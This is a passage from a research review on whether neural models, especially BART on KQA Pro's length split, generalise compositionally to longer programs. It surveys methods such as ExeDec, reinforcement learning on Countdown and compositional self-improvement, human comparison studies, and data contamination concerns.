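Shi and colleagues used exhaustive search to ensure that DeepCoder's test tasks had no shorter solutions, so a five-line task needs five lines. Across five tests of generalisation, including the length split, ExeDec's average success rate on DeepCoder was 4.4 times that of an ordinary transformer and 18 percentage points higher, which implies a rise from about 5% to about 23%. On the length split, a version that ran each line but didn't predict intermediate results did slightly better than the full system. Most of the benefit for longer programs therefore seems to come from working one line at a time and using the actual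 result of each line.

PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, gained little from similar prompting. On DeepCoder problems of at most three lines, it solved up to 59 of 200 when the examples in the prompt resembled the test problems. On the length test, it solved at most five of 200 with any method and notation Shi and colleagues used.

ExeDec also needs training programs that are already divided into lines. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*. Their Neural Language Interpreter learns its own small programming language from inputs and outputs alone. An encoder turns these examples into a sequence of tokens, whose meanings are learned in training. A second network then executes the tokens one by one, using the same weights at every step.

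In one experiment, the system trained on shifting a sequence left by one to five places. It learned to use one token for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two. For a shift of eight places, larger than any in training, it used the first token four times and the second twice.

The encoder could not find such programs by itself, and its accuracy was 0% on shifts of six to ten places. Macfarlane and colleagues then let the system search for a better program by making small adjustments to the tokens, guided by how well the program reproduced the examples. This search raised accuracy to 99%. Averaged over this and two similar tasks, accuracy fell from 97% to between 1% and 5% when they removed step-by-step execution or replaced the distinct tokens with continuous values.

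On DeepCoder, the system performed about as well as ExeDec without training on a program. It also handled longer programs better than a related system that represents a whole program as a single vector. But the search takes a lot of computation, starting from 1,024 points for each DeepCoder task. The language also has no conditions, and its operations can't take arguments, so "add 3" and "add 4" need separate tokens.

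These methods are given the desired output as part of the task, so they can check whether a program is finished and correct. A question-answering parser, such as one for KQA Pro, could run an unfinished program, but it has no correct answer to compare the result with. It would still have to infer from the question whether another step is missing.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning lets a model try many outputs and makes the successful ones more likely. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can be combined to reach 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

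Three sizes of Qwen2.5 were trained on puzzles with three or four numbers. Most of the reward was for a correct expression, and the rest was for correct formatting. The table shows Pass@32, the percentage of puzzles solved in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 100 | 94 | 68 | 41 |
| 3 billion | 100 | 95 | 68 | 45 |
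| 7 billion | 100 | 98 | 75 | 45 |

The models clearly solved puzzles larger than those they were trained on. However, pass@32 is a generous measure, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model could produce most kinds of five-number solution long before it could do so reliably. Some of the decline would occur even with training on larger puzzles, because each extra number allows far more possible expressions.

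Park and colleagues also tested new combinations at familiar lengths. They removed the pattern A/B + C and every four-number pattern extending it from the training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, starting with A/B + C.

Accuracy also depended on the shape of the expression. Among four-number expressions with division at the top, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when it used a balanced shape such as (A + B)/(C + D), 77% when the longer part came first, and 61% when the longer part came last, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues attribute the last result to the model having to commit to the division before it has worked out the divisor. This problem should be smaller in KoPL, whose post-order notation puts both branches before the function that combines them.

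Rewards only help if the model sometimes succeeds. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan and colleagues (2025), provides a good test of this with invented string functions. One function might turn "kqz" into "k-q-z", and the next might move the first letter to the end. *Compositional Self-Improvement*, by Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), credits Yuan and colleagues with showing that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has. But when Shin and colleagues trained a small transformer on chains of one or two functions and then rewarded it for solving chains of five, it never produced a correct answer and so never received a reward.

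Park and colleagues instead criticise studies like that of Yuan and colleagues for treating composition as a simple chain and all operations as equally difficult, which they say hides the effect of an expression's shape.

The same limitation may explain why reinforcement learning helped Fu and Liu's models so little on SCAN's length split, since a model can't be rewarded for getting long commands right if training contains none.

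### Letting a model make its own longer examples

Shin and colleagues propose creating the missing longer examples from the model's own answers. The model solves the parts of a longer problem, a fixed rule joins its answers, and the model trains on the whole problem with the joined answer. After a few rounds, it can solve longer problems directly, and its new answers can serve as parts of still longer ones.

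The test used Bash pipelines, which are chains of commands where each command processes the output of the one before. For example, the instruction "Step 1: output the first 5 lines. Step 2: sort in descending order" becomes `head -5 | sort -r`. A two-billion-parameter model first learned 119 single commands, then trained on pipelines of two, three and four commands that it had assembled itself. For comparison, another copy of the model trained on its own attempts at whole pipelines, but that training made little difference.

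The method also improved accuracy on pipelines of five and six commands, longer than any in training. The model continued to train on 30 of the commands individually, but they never occurred in the assembled pipelines. The table gives average accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands.

| Commands in the test pipeline | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| all occurred in training pipelines | 88 |
| one occurred only by itself | 73 |
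| all occurred only by themselves | 46 |

The test with these 30 commands resembles SCAN's "jump" split. The model learned to write longer pipelines, but this skill only partly generalises across the commands it knows.

Shin and colleagues identify three ways the method can fail and isolate each in a simple task. One is that the parts may be wrong. In a maze task, they trained models on single rooms and gradually added more rooms. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on one room reached 80.9% on mazes of two to thirteen rooms, while one that started with 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

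The joining rule may also be wrong. Adding 1160 and 2245 in two-digit blocks gives 33 and 105, and writing these side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405. When Shin and colleagues did not filter out such cases, the model's accuracy on long sums rose at first and then fell.

Even correct examples may be incomplete. To find the longest run of a repeated symbol, the model split the string in two, found the longest run in each half, and kept the longer one. It therefore failed on strings whose longest run crossed the split.

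The first two problems determine how accurate the joined answers are. If ε is the share of examples with at least one wrong part and ξ is the share on which the joining rule would fail even with correct parts, the share of wrong answers is at most ε + ξ. Training on joined answers is therefore better than training on direct attempts if ε + ξ is below the error rate of those attempts. This is usually easy to achieve on problems the model can hardly solve.

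Training on imperfect answers can also get reinforcement learning started. After brief training on joined answers, only 77% of which were right, the transformer that had never solved a chain of five string functions began to earn rewards and improved steadily. On Python programs that combine three functions, the same preparation led to 55.6% accuracy with half the compute, compared with 54.3% for reinforcement learning alone with the full amount.

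KQA Pro seems well suited to this method, because its generator already makes questions longer by replacing a name with a description. The programs would be easy to join, but the questions would be harder, since a natural question doesn't list its steps in order as the Bash descriptions do. A person or a language model would have to write long, fluent questions that keep every condition.

### Practising every kind of step

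Xu and colleagues' MicroPy network could run programs much longer than those it was trained on because the language has only a few kinds of step. A network that can perform each kind of step in any context can run a program of any length, as long as the unfinished work fits in its input.

To cover the rarer arrangements of unfinished operations, Xu and colleagues generated part of the training data backwards. They chose an arrangement, built a program that would reach it, and trained the network on that one step. In the test, the network performed nearly 225,000 steps from 252 program runs without a wrong token.

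This required deleting finished work. If the text had kept every earlier step, many of the longer runs would have exceeded the network's limit of 4,096 tokens. Deletion kept the input within that limit however long the program ran. The network has other limits, such as a fixed supply of names. Xu and colleagues trained it only once.

This method wouldn't apply directly to a KoPL parser, which writes programs and doesn't run them, but its way of choosing training data might. One could check which functions follow which in KQA Pro's short programs, and add short examples of any combination that is rare or missing.

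### Who provides the structure

All of these methods rely on long programs being made of familiar parts, but the researchers themselves often did some of the work of finding those parts.

| Method | What people provide | What the system has to find |
|---|---|---|
| NQG-T5 | the general form of a rule | the rules and how to apply them |
| Least-to-most prompting | examples of how to split a problem | how to split and solve new problems |
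| ExeDec | training programs divided into lines | intermediate results and the next line |
| Neural Language Interpreter | step-by-step execution with a limited set of tokens | what the tokens mean and how to combine them |
| Reinforcement learning on Countdown | a check of the final answer | how to build an expression |
| Compositional self-improvement | the parts of each problem and a joining rule | how to solve the whole problem directly |
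| MicroPy | every kind of step, and software that deletes finished work | how to carry out each step in new surroundings |

The near-perfect results mostly come from methods that provide a lot of structure, on artificial tasks where the parts are easy to identify. The Neural Language Interpreter is a partial exception because it found its own operations. However, its perfect-looking programs for longer shifts only repeat two of them. In Countdown, where the models had to find the structure themselves, they improved on longer puzzles but remained far from reliable. The tasks are too different to show how much of this gap is due to the method.

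The methods also differ in when people provide the structure. Least-to-most prompting splits every new problem at test time, while compositional self-improvement uses the split only to create training examples, and the Bash model then writes the whole pipeline by itself. Its success on pipelines of five and six commands is therefore better evidence that the network has learned to extend a pipeline, even though it didn't discover the parts.

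Training on longer self-made examples also changes what a productivity split measures. Adding ten-function programs to KQA Pro's short training programs might raise accuracy on the existing test set only because the training set would then contain programs as long as most of those in the test set. Testing whether the parser can generalise to longer programs would require test programs longer than the added examples, as in the Bash experiment.

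## What an accuracy drop can say about compositional structure

Cao and colleagues concluded only that compositional generalisation in pretrained models needs more research. It is tempting to go further and infer from the 12.69-point drop that BART has not learned compositional structure, meaning a set of reusable operations and the rules for combining them. That argument has four premises:

1. BART is less accurate on the productivity split than on the random split.
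2. This is because the test programs are longer than the training programs.
3. The training programs contain enough evidence to work out how longer ones are built.
4. A model that had learned the operations and rules would write longer programs about as accurately as short ones.

The conclusion is that BART has not learned them.

Nobody disputes the drop. Unseen length probably explains only three to nine points of it, but the control needed to determine the exact figure is missing. The claims about the training evidence and about what a competent model would do are harder to judge. The conclusion also assumes that learning is all or nothing, but BART may have learned to reuse some operations and not others. Its accuracy fell by 23.30 points on qualifier questions but only 1.90 on comparisons.

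### Whether short programs reveal the rule

A test is fair only if the training data shows which rule the model must apply. Most English adjectives that can follow a verb can also precede a noun ("the cat is sleepy", "the sleepy cat"), but "asleep" can't. A learner who has met a new adjective only after verbs can't know whether it can also precede a noun. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) gives this example and argues that one of the hardest tests in COGS is unfair in the same way.

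In this test, which Petty and colleagues also used, phrases such as "on the mat" modify only objects in training and then modify subjects in testing. A small transformer without pretraining got none of the test sentences right. It got 98% right on another COGS test, where certain names occur only on their own in training and then appear as subjects and objects. Jabbar and colleagues attribute the difference to the rest of the training data. Other names occur there as both subjects and objects, so the model only has to recognise the new ones as names. But no phrase modifies a subject in the training data, so the data is equally consistent with a language that forbids modifying subjects.

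Adding some subjects modified by "beside" phrases to the training data improved accuracy. Without these examples, the pretrained T5-base scored 76% on a reformatted version of the test, presumably because its pretraining data contained such sentences in ordinary English.

Length tests always have some of this ambiguity, because no set of short programs proves that longer ones follow the same rules. SCAN's training data also fits a rule that every output ends by step 23. KQA Pro provides better evidence that longer programs follow the same rules, because its programs of four or five functions are long enough to put one description inside another, as in a question about someone's father's father. BART's pretraining also included plenty of English with several such phrases in a row. The premise about training evidence is plausible for KQA Pro, although a learner still has to assume that a step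 it has seen once or twice can be repeated.

### Competence and performance

The premise about what a competent model would do is too strong. Each extra function is another chance to slip, and slips alone could lower accuracy by seven to ten points on programs of nine or ten functions. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance raises a more general objection, since people can know a rule and still fail to apply it when a sentence strains their memory.

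Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, compare these two sentences:

- The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away.
- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.

The sentences contain the same twelve words, so length doesn't explain the difference in difficulty. People struggle to memorise or paraphrase sentences with this kind of double nesting, and often judge them ungrammatical. According to *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*, two levels are the most people can manage. Difficulty at two levels also depends on the wording. For example, "The reporter who everyone that I met trusts said the president won't resign yet" is fairly easy to understand.

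If such failures don't show that people lack the rule, BART's failures on long programs may not show that BART lacks it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines, whose failures can also be superficial.

Christiansen and Chater don't accept this defence even for people. They point out that nested sentences are harder in some languages than in others, that training improves adults' comprehension, and that better-educated people understand complex recursive sentences better. A fixed memory limit wouldn't produce these differences. In their view, people learn to handle nesting from experience with particular constructions and never have a rule that allows unlimited nesting. If they are right, a network that does worse beyond the structures it was trained on resembles people more than Chomsky's account suggests.

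Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) also tested people on a task like SCAN in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*. They recruited 30 people online to learn an invented language. Four of its words stood for coloured circles, and three were functions. For example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" turned the circle before it into three, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. Participants studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen during the test.

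The most complex study example had five words, two function applications and four circles. The longest test instruction had six words, three function applications and six circles.

| Test | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| New instructions with a single function | 84.3 |
| New combinations of functions | 76.0 |
| Instructions longer than any studied | 72.5 |

(These averages leave out people who failed attention checks or didn't complete the study phase. Only 20 remained for the combinations.)

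Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples got at most 2.5% of the test instructions right. The participants had a lifetime of experience with language that the networks lacked, so the comparison is uneven, but the participants clearly went beyond what they had studied.

The human participants' accuracy also dropped by 11.8 points between single functions and the longest instructions. The tasks have little in common, so the similarity to BART's 12.69-point drop is a coincidence. But people can evidently have considerable compositional ability and still show a drop of this size. Some participants hadn't learned the rules. In about a quarter of all errors, people gave one circle for each word, as if the functions were ordinary words. An average of 72.5% can therefore include both people who know the rules but sometimes slip and people who never learned them.

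A fair comparison needs a human score like this one, but KQA Pro has none for its long questions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence.

### Failing just past the training range

A good reply to the competence defence is that there is no reason to expect a limit on memory or attention to coincide with the length at which researchers happened to split the data. If a model fails just past its longest training example, it seems to have learned something about the range of lengths it was trained on instead of a general rule.

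*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. It studies meta-learning for compositionality, a method that Lake and Baroni published in 2023 as evidence that an ordinary network can generalise systematically. The network trains on many small invented languages, each with its own words and rules, and learns to infer a new language from 14 examples.

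Willkomm and colleagues trained such a transformer on inputs and outputs of at most eight tokens. It got 95.2% of new instructions right on the standard test. When they gave it the first eight tokens of a longer correct answer, it ended its output there with a probability of at least 98%.

Accuracy also fell on inputs just past the training range. With outputs of familiar length, it declined gradually from 98.4% for two-token inputs to 64.5% for eight-token inputs, then dropped to 16.3% for nine-token inputs. A general difficulty with longer inputs could explain the gradual decline, but hardly the sudden drop at nine tokens.

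Even a sudden drop in accuracy at the edge of the training range may have little to do with composition, because Newman and colleagues' transformers failed on longer SCAN commands mostly by ending their output in the wrong place. Such a drop is a reason to investigate further, and a good first step is to move the length cutoff between training and test. The drop would move with the cutoff if the model had learned the limit from its training data, but not if the cause were a fixed limit on capacity.

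Cao and colleagues didn't publish BART's accuracy at each program length on KQA Pro, so we can't tell whether it declines gradually or drops sharply at the cutoff.

### The case for BART

The same result also supports a more favourable reading, that BART must be assembling long programs from smaller pieces. If it had only memorised whole programs, it could produce almost none of the correct programs on the productivity split, because nearly all of them are longer than any in training. It could still get some answers right by luck, especially on yes-or-no questions, but nowhere near 77.86%.

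A classification by the philosopher Robert Hadley, which Vegner and colleagues apply to modern benchmarks, helps to say how much ability this requires. It has three levels:

- **Weak systematicity:** handling new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word is in a position it has occupied before.
- **Quasi-systematicity:** doing the same inside embedded clauses, provided that the clause and the main sentence both have familiar structures.
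- **Strong systematicity:** handling words in positions they have never occupied.

Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity gives no productivity, because a longer sentence always puts some word in a new position. They also conjecture that quasi-systematicity gives partial productivity and strong systematicity gives full productivity.

Many of KQA Pro's long questions are familiar questions with a name replaced by a familiar description. Quasi-systematicity is enough to answer these, and BART's score is decent evidence that BART has roughly this ability. The score isn't evidence that BART has strong systematicity, because most of the test probably doesn't require it.

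One objection is that BART only recombines fragments and has no rules. Willkomm and colleagues argue this about their own networks. Their transformer got more than 93% right on rules that output between two and eight copies of their arguments, including lengths that were rare in training. It got 0% right on rules that output a single argument once, which are simpler but never occurred in training. It could also answer both parts of a two-rule chain correctly and still fail on the whole chain. One would expect these mistakes from a network that recombines patterns from its training.

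Researchers could run similar tests on KQA Pro by asking BART each part of a long question separately and comparing the results with its answer to the whole, or by adding a new KoPL function that occurs only in short programs. But fragments and rules are not sharply distinct. The smallest fragment of a KoPL program is a single function with its arguments, and a model that can attach any such fragment to any other that fits effectively has the rule.

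### Different ways of getting the right answer

A model's answers don't show how it computed them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) investigated this with two-step tasks, such as giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. It used the logit lens, which translates a network's internal state at each layer into the words that state most resembles.

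One would expect a model asked for the Spanish opposite of "bogus" to find "authentic" first and then translate it to "auténtico". On this task, the English opposite did appear in the middle layers of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. But when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually didn't appear at any layer. The model seemed to go directly from the film to the year.

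Whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to accuracy and depended more on how the model represents words. If roughly the same shift leads from every starting word to its final answer, the model tends to skip the intermediate answer. The logit lens could miss an intermediate answer stored in another form, but Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second technique, and their interventions on the model's internal states supported the distinction between computing the intermediate answer and skipping it.

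Models sometimes fail to combine two steps that they can do separately. Llama 3's measured rate of this failure fell from 72% at one billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answered without extra reasoning.

Vegner and colleagues point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about systematic representations, while most tests measure systematic behaviour. A model that fails a valid test may have no systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them. In one experiment they describe, researchers could read the relevant variables from a transformer's internal states, but the transformer didn't use them on new kinds of tasks and failed.

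Success can also mislead. Another transformer learned to give directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan and predicted the next turn very accurately. But the street map reconstructed from its behaviour contained impossible roads, and far fewer of its routes were valid when researchers forced it to take detours.

Researchers could test whether BART uses the same internal mechanism for `Relate` wherever the function occurs by swapping its internal states between short and long questions and checking whether the right part of the program changes. Nobody appears to have done this.

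There isn't even an agreed measure of how much compositional structure a model has to learn. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, propose one based on compression. Suppose two pieces of code each contain the same block once. Turning the block into a reusable function doesn't shorten either piece by itself, but it does shorten the two together. Let A and B be the best libraries of reusable parts for the separate pieces, and C the best library for both together. The new compositional structure is then

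K(C | A, B)

which is the length of the shortest program that can produce C from A and B. It is close to zero if the pieces are unrelated, or if one library already covers both.

Kolmogorov complexity (K) cannot be computed in general, so Elmoznino and colleagues approximate it. Because their definition describes data rather than learners, it might show whether KQA Pro's long programs contain structure that the short ones lack, but not whether BART has learned that structure.

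### Whether compositional tests agree

If length splits and similar tests measured one underlying ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this with six models, including BART and T5, on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. For any two splits, they compared the models in all 15 possible pairs and scored how often the same model did better on both splits, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

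The average score was 0.22. Ignoring ties, two splits with that score agree on about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Repeating the same split with different random seeds gave 0.76, or about 88% agreement. Only ten of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold Sun and colleagues set for high agreement.

Two length splits can disagree as well:

| Model | SCAN length split (%) | GeoQuery length split (%) |
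|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no pretraining | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| T5 | 14.1 | 41.1 |

In general, splits of the same dataset agreed more than splits of the same type. Datasets with human-written questions agreed fairly well with each other (0.54), while artificial datasets agreed poorly with each other (0.22) and with the human-written ones (0.19).

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since most of the models score close to zero on several of SCAN's splits, where small differences determine their ranking. Rankings also don't measure the size of a drop. Even so, BART's result on KQA Pro is a poor basis for predicting its result on another length test, particularly an artificial one.

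Accuracy can depend on the format of the answers as much as on the task. The reformatted version of COGS removes irrelevant symbols from the logical formulas without changing their meaning. Vegner and colleagues report that the same models do much better on this version's tests of new structures than on the original's. A low score on the original therefore partly reflects trouble with the notation.

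### When nobody knows what a model has read

A productivity split relies on researchers knowing the length of the longest program the model was trained on. They know this for BART on KQA Pro because BART was released in 2019, before KoPL existed, and could only have been trained on KoPL programs during fine-tuning. Its training had certainly included long English sentences and probably some code, but no long KoPL programs.

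That certainty doesn't extend to current models. KQA Pro's public files contain programs for about 90% of its questions, and for about the same share of the questions in the productivity split's test set. A 2026 model that did very well on this split might have been trained on most of the programs it was being tested on.

Familiar words can also help a model. In COGS, words such as "hedgehog" appear in only one grammatical role in the training data and in another in the test data. A pretrained model has already seen "hedgehog" in every role. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, replaced these words with either invented strings like "bahufowu", which don't occur in T5's pretraining text, or new symbols whose internal vectors started at random.

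T5's accuracy on the whole generalisation test fell from 83% to between 64% and 69% with the invented strings, and to 32% with the new symbols. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier results overestimated compositional generalisation by 14 to 19 percentage points based on the invented strings, or by about 51 based on the new symbols. The table gives accuracy only on sentences that contain the replaced words, so it excludes the tests of new structures.

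| Replacement | Familiar role (%) | New role (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 |
| Invented strings | 70–78 | 74–80 |
| New symbols | 79 | 37 |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones. Its lower score seems to come from trouble with the strings themselves, so it doesn't show that T5 is bad at recombining words. With the new symbols, T5 was less than half as accurate in new roles as in familiar ones, which is a failure to generalise.

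*Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024) takes a similar precaution with facts. It tests productivity and systematicity on a synthetic knowledge graph, so the model can't have learned the answers in pretraining. Such precautions work less well for length, because a model that has learned to write long nested code may transfer that skill even when the names, facts and query language are invented. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models whose training researchers control.

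### Current models and longer programs

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) tests systematicity and makes no claims about productivity, because nobody can check what large models have read. Language models translate questions such as "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" into SPARQL. The largest questions describe someone through three chains of three links each. The models trained on smaller questions that together contained every part of the larger ones.

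In practice, the experiment is close to a productivity split. The smaller half of the remaining questions went into the validation set and the larger half into the test set. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that did best after fine-tuning. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the query's results match the correct ones.

| Largest training questions, as a share of the full pattern | Training score | Test score | Consistency score on the test |
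|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The consistency score counts a correct answer only if the model also gets every smaller question within it right. It also penalises a wrong answer if the model got enough of the parts right to cover the whole. This tests composition more closely than plain accuracy does, but it is strict. Each full pattern yields 37 questions on average, and a model that was 99% reliable on each question would get all 37 right only 69% of the time.

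No model scored above 0.57, even when the input included solved questions covering all the parts. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that their results don't justify assuming that language models work compositionally. That conclusion is fair for the models they used, but they don't report how well a model does after training on the largest questions, so some of the decline may be because larger questions are harder in general.

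Newer systems do well at writing SPARQL, but their tests don't separate long queries from short ones. In *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report that their system came first of eight, with up to 59% higher accuracy than the runner-up. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for a 27-billion-parameter model that was given a full description of the database's vocabulary.

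Tests of longer reasoning chains have given mixed results. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked models with 7 to 13 billion parameters questions about historical dates that required combining several facts. They counted only cases where the model reliably knew every fact and could answer each sub-question separately. When a question required six facts, the models still failed at least two-thirds of the time. Training on chains of certain lengths helped a lot at those lengths but only a little at others. Letting the models reason in writing cut failures to between a third and a fifth, so having to answer immediately was much of the problem.

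The failure rate also depended strongly on the type of question. With four facts, one model failed on 38.5% of questions of one type and 92.9% of another, so the number of steps is a crude measure of difficulty.

By contrast, *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning on two-link chains, which scored 90.7% on three-link chains and 88.0% on five-link chains. If errors were independent and each link had the error rate implied by the three-link score, accuracy on five-link chains would have been 85.0%, so this model shows no sign of becoming less reliable per link as chains get longer.

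Performance on longer tasks also now depends less on what a network can do in one go. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model inside a harness, which is software that stores the data and runs code for the model. The model could read small portions of the data and hand parts of the job to other copies of itself. After training only on short tasks, it did nearly as well on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The same model without the harness improved less on long tasks, even though it often did better on the short ones.

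On some tasks, the model had learned to write a short program that works for any amount of data. On others, it split the data into small pieces, so each copy of the model still had a familiar job to do. The whole system can therefore handle much longer tasks without the network processing an unfamiliar length. Fodor and Pylyshyn's Turing machine similarly gains capacity from extra tape.

Without such help, a large amount of material can itself lower accuracy. *LOCA-bench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, now a year old, fell from 96.0% to 34.0% as the description of its working environment grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

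Coding agents, which combine a language model with a harness, can write programs far longer than any in KQA Pro, but these programs don't show whether the model can go beyond the lengths it trained on. The agents can work on one part of a program at a time, and outsiders usually don't know how long the programs in the model's training data were.
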